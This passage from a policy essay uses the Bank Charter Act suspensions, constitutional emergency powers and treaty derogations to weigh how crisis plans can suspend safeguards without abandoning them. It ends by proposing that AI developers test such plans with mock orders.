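Britain also broke a financial rule three times in peacetime without abandoning it. The Bank Charter Act of 1844 let the Bank of England issue £14 million of notes backed by securities and required it to back any further notes with bullion. The limit was meant to stop the Bank from issuing too much money, but in a panic it also stopped the Bank from lending to sound businesses that needed cash.

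The Act had no escape clause, so ministers improvised one. In the panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866, the government wrote to the Bank, inviting it to exceed the limit and promising to ask Parliament to legalize any breach. In return, the Bank had to charge interest of at least 8 percent in 1847 and 10 percent in the later crises. It broke the limit only in 1857. In the other two panics, the news that it could lend freely was enough to calm people. The limit came back into force after each crisis.

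The high interest rate gave borrowers a reason to stop relying on the exception once the panic had passed. A safety plan could similarly make it burdensome to keep a safeguard suspended. For example, the cabinet secretary who ordered the suspension might have to sign a new justification every week and send it to Congress. Few officials would keep doing that for a suspension they no longer needed.

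The ministers who let the Bank break the rule also wanted the rule to survive, an advantage planners can't count on. A government that sees a safeguard as a nuisance might write the same letter and never withdraw it.

### Emergency powers and treaty derogations

Constitutions are the best place to see what happens when the people who invoke an exception also gain from it. About nine in ten contain emergency provisions, which typically let a government act faster and restrict some rights. *Emergencies* (2022), by Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, compares these provisions with what happened after natural disasters.

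Bjørnskov and Voigt found that the more advantages a constitution gave the executive in an emergency, the more people died in disasters of similar severity. They had expected stronger emergency powers to save lives. Basic rights also suffered more where governments could easily declare an emergency. They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. The comparison can't prove this, because countries that give their leaders sweeping powers may also have worse hospitals or weaker building codes. Still, the finding is a good reason to distrust an escape clause that officials can invoke on their own word.

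Human rights treaties have a more demanding procedure. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may suspend, or *derogate* from, some of its duties in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. It has to proclaim the emergency, take only the measures that the situation strictly requires, and tell the other parties what it has suspended and why. It can never suspend certain protections, such as the ban on torture. A crisis safety plan could copy this structure, with a short list of safeguards that nobody may suspend and a requirement to give notice when suspending any of the others.

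Emilie Hafner-Burton, Laurence Helfer and Christopher Fariss studied derogations from 1976 to 2007 in *Emergency and Escape* (2011) and found that the governments most likely to file them were stable democracies and others whose voters and courts could hold leaders to account. Such governments use the notice to gain time and legal leeway at home. Governments that face no such pressure can restrict rights without telling anyone. The procedure therefore works mainly in countries whose domestic institutions already work, and a count of notices would make the most careful countries look like the worst offenders.

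After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Britain suspended some of its obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. Its formal notice of the suspension gave judges a dated document with stated reasons to review. In December 2004 the country's highest court ruled 8–1 that the detention was disproportionate and discriminatory. By then, detainees had spent up to three years in custody. The government gave up the power a few months later and replaced it with restrictions on suspects' movements.

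A notice without an end date is much weaker. Israel declared a state of emergency in 1948 and gave notice of it when it ratified the Covenant in 1991. Its parliament kept renewing the emergency for decades afterward.

### The five conditions against the evidence

The theory of commitment suggested five conditions for a promise that holds. They fare unevenly against these trials and records.

| Condition | Support | Most relevant evidence |
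|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger | Some, indirect | Rights suffer more where governments can declare emergencies easily |
| Outside enforcer | Mixed | States keep many alliance promises without one; British judges ended a wartime-style detention power |
| Escape clause with terms of return | Good for measurable promises | Britain and the United States returned to gold at the old price |
| Bearable cost | Largely untested | Britain's costly return to gold lasted six years |
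| Prior knowledge | Good, but knowledge alone is not enough | Crisis plans did little where clinicians had not engaged with them |

Nobody has compared similar alliances with clear and vague triggers and shown that the clear ones hold more often. The measured rate of kept promises tripled once researchers read the treaties' exact terms, which can look like evidence for clear triggers, but the rate rose because the measurement improved, not because states behaved differently. Leaders who are unsure whether they will fight may also choose vague wording on purpose.

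Some promises are kept without an enforcer. States have honored roughly half to two-thirds of their wartime commitments with no court above them, probably because other governments were watching. The case that matters most here, in which the enforcer belongs to the state that wants to break the promise, is untested. The British detention ruling is encouraging, but it concerned a government that accepted the judges' authority and was not in the middle of an invasion.

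Researchers have not isolated the effect of a bearable burden in any of these settings. Surgical checklists take very little effort to follow and some teams still abandon them, so a light burden isn't enough to ensure that a plan is followed. The psychiatric trials suggest that the people who could override a plan need to have helped write it, not just known about it beforehand, because sending them a copy changes little.

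Developers could test some of this themselves. The surgical trial needed only 17 teams because each one worked both with and without the checklists. Several AI companies could give their security, legal and monitoring teams a series of realistic mock orders, randomly choose which ones the teams handle with a written plan, and have outsiders count how many safeguards are still running at the end. They could also invite government officials to help write half of the plans, then see whether those officials follow them more closely than the ones they only received by email.
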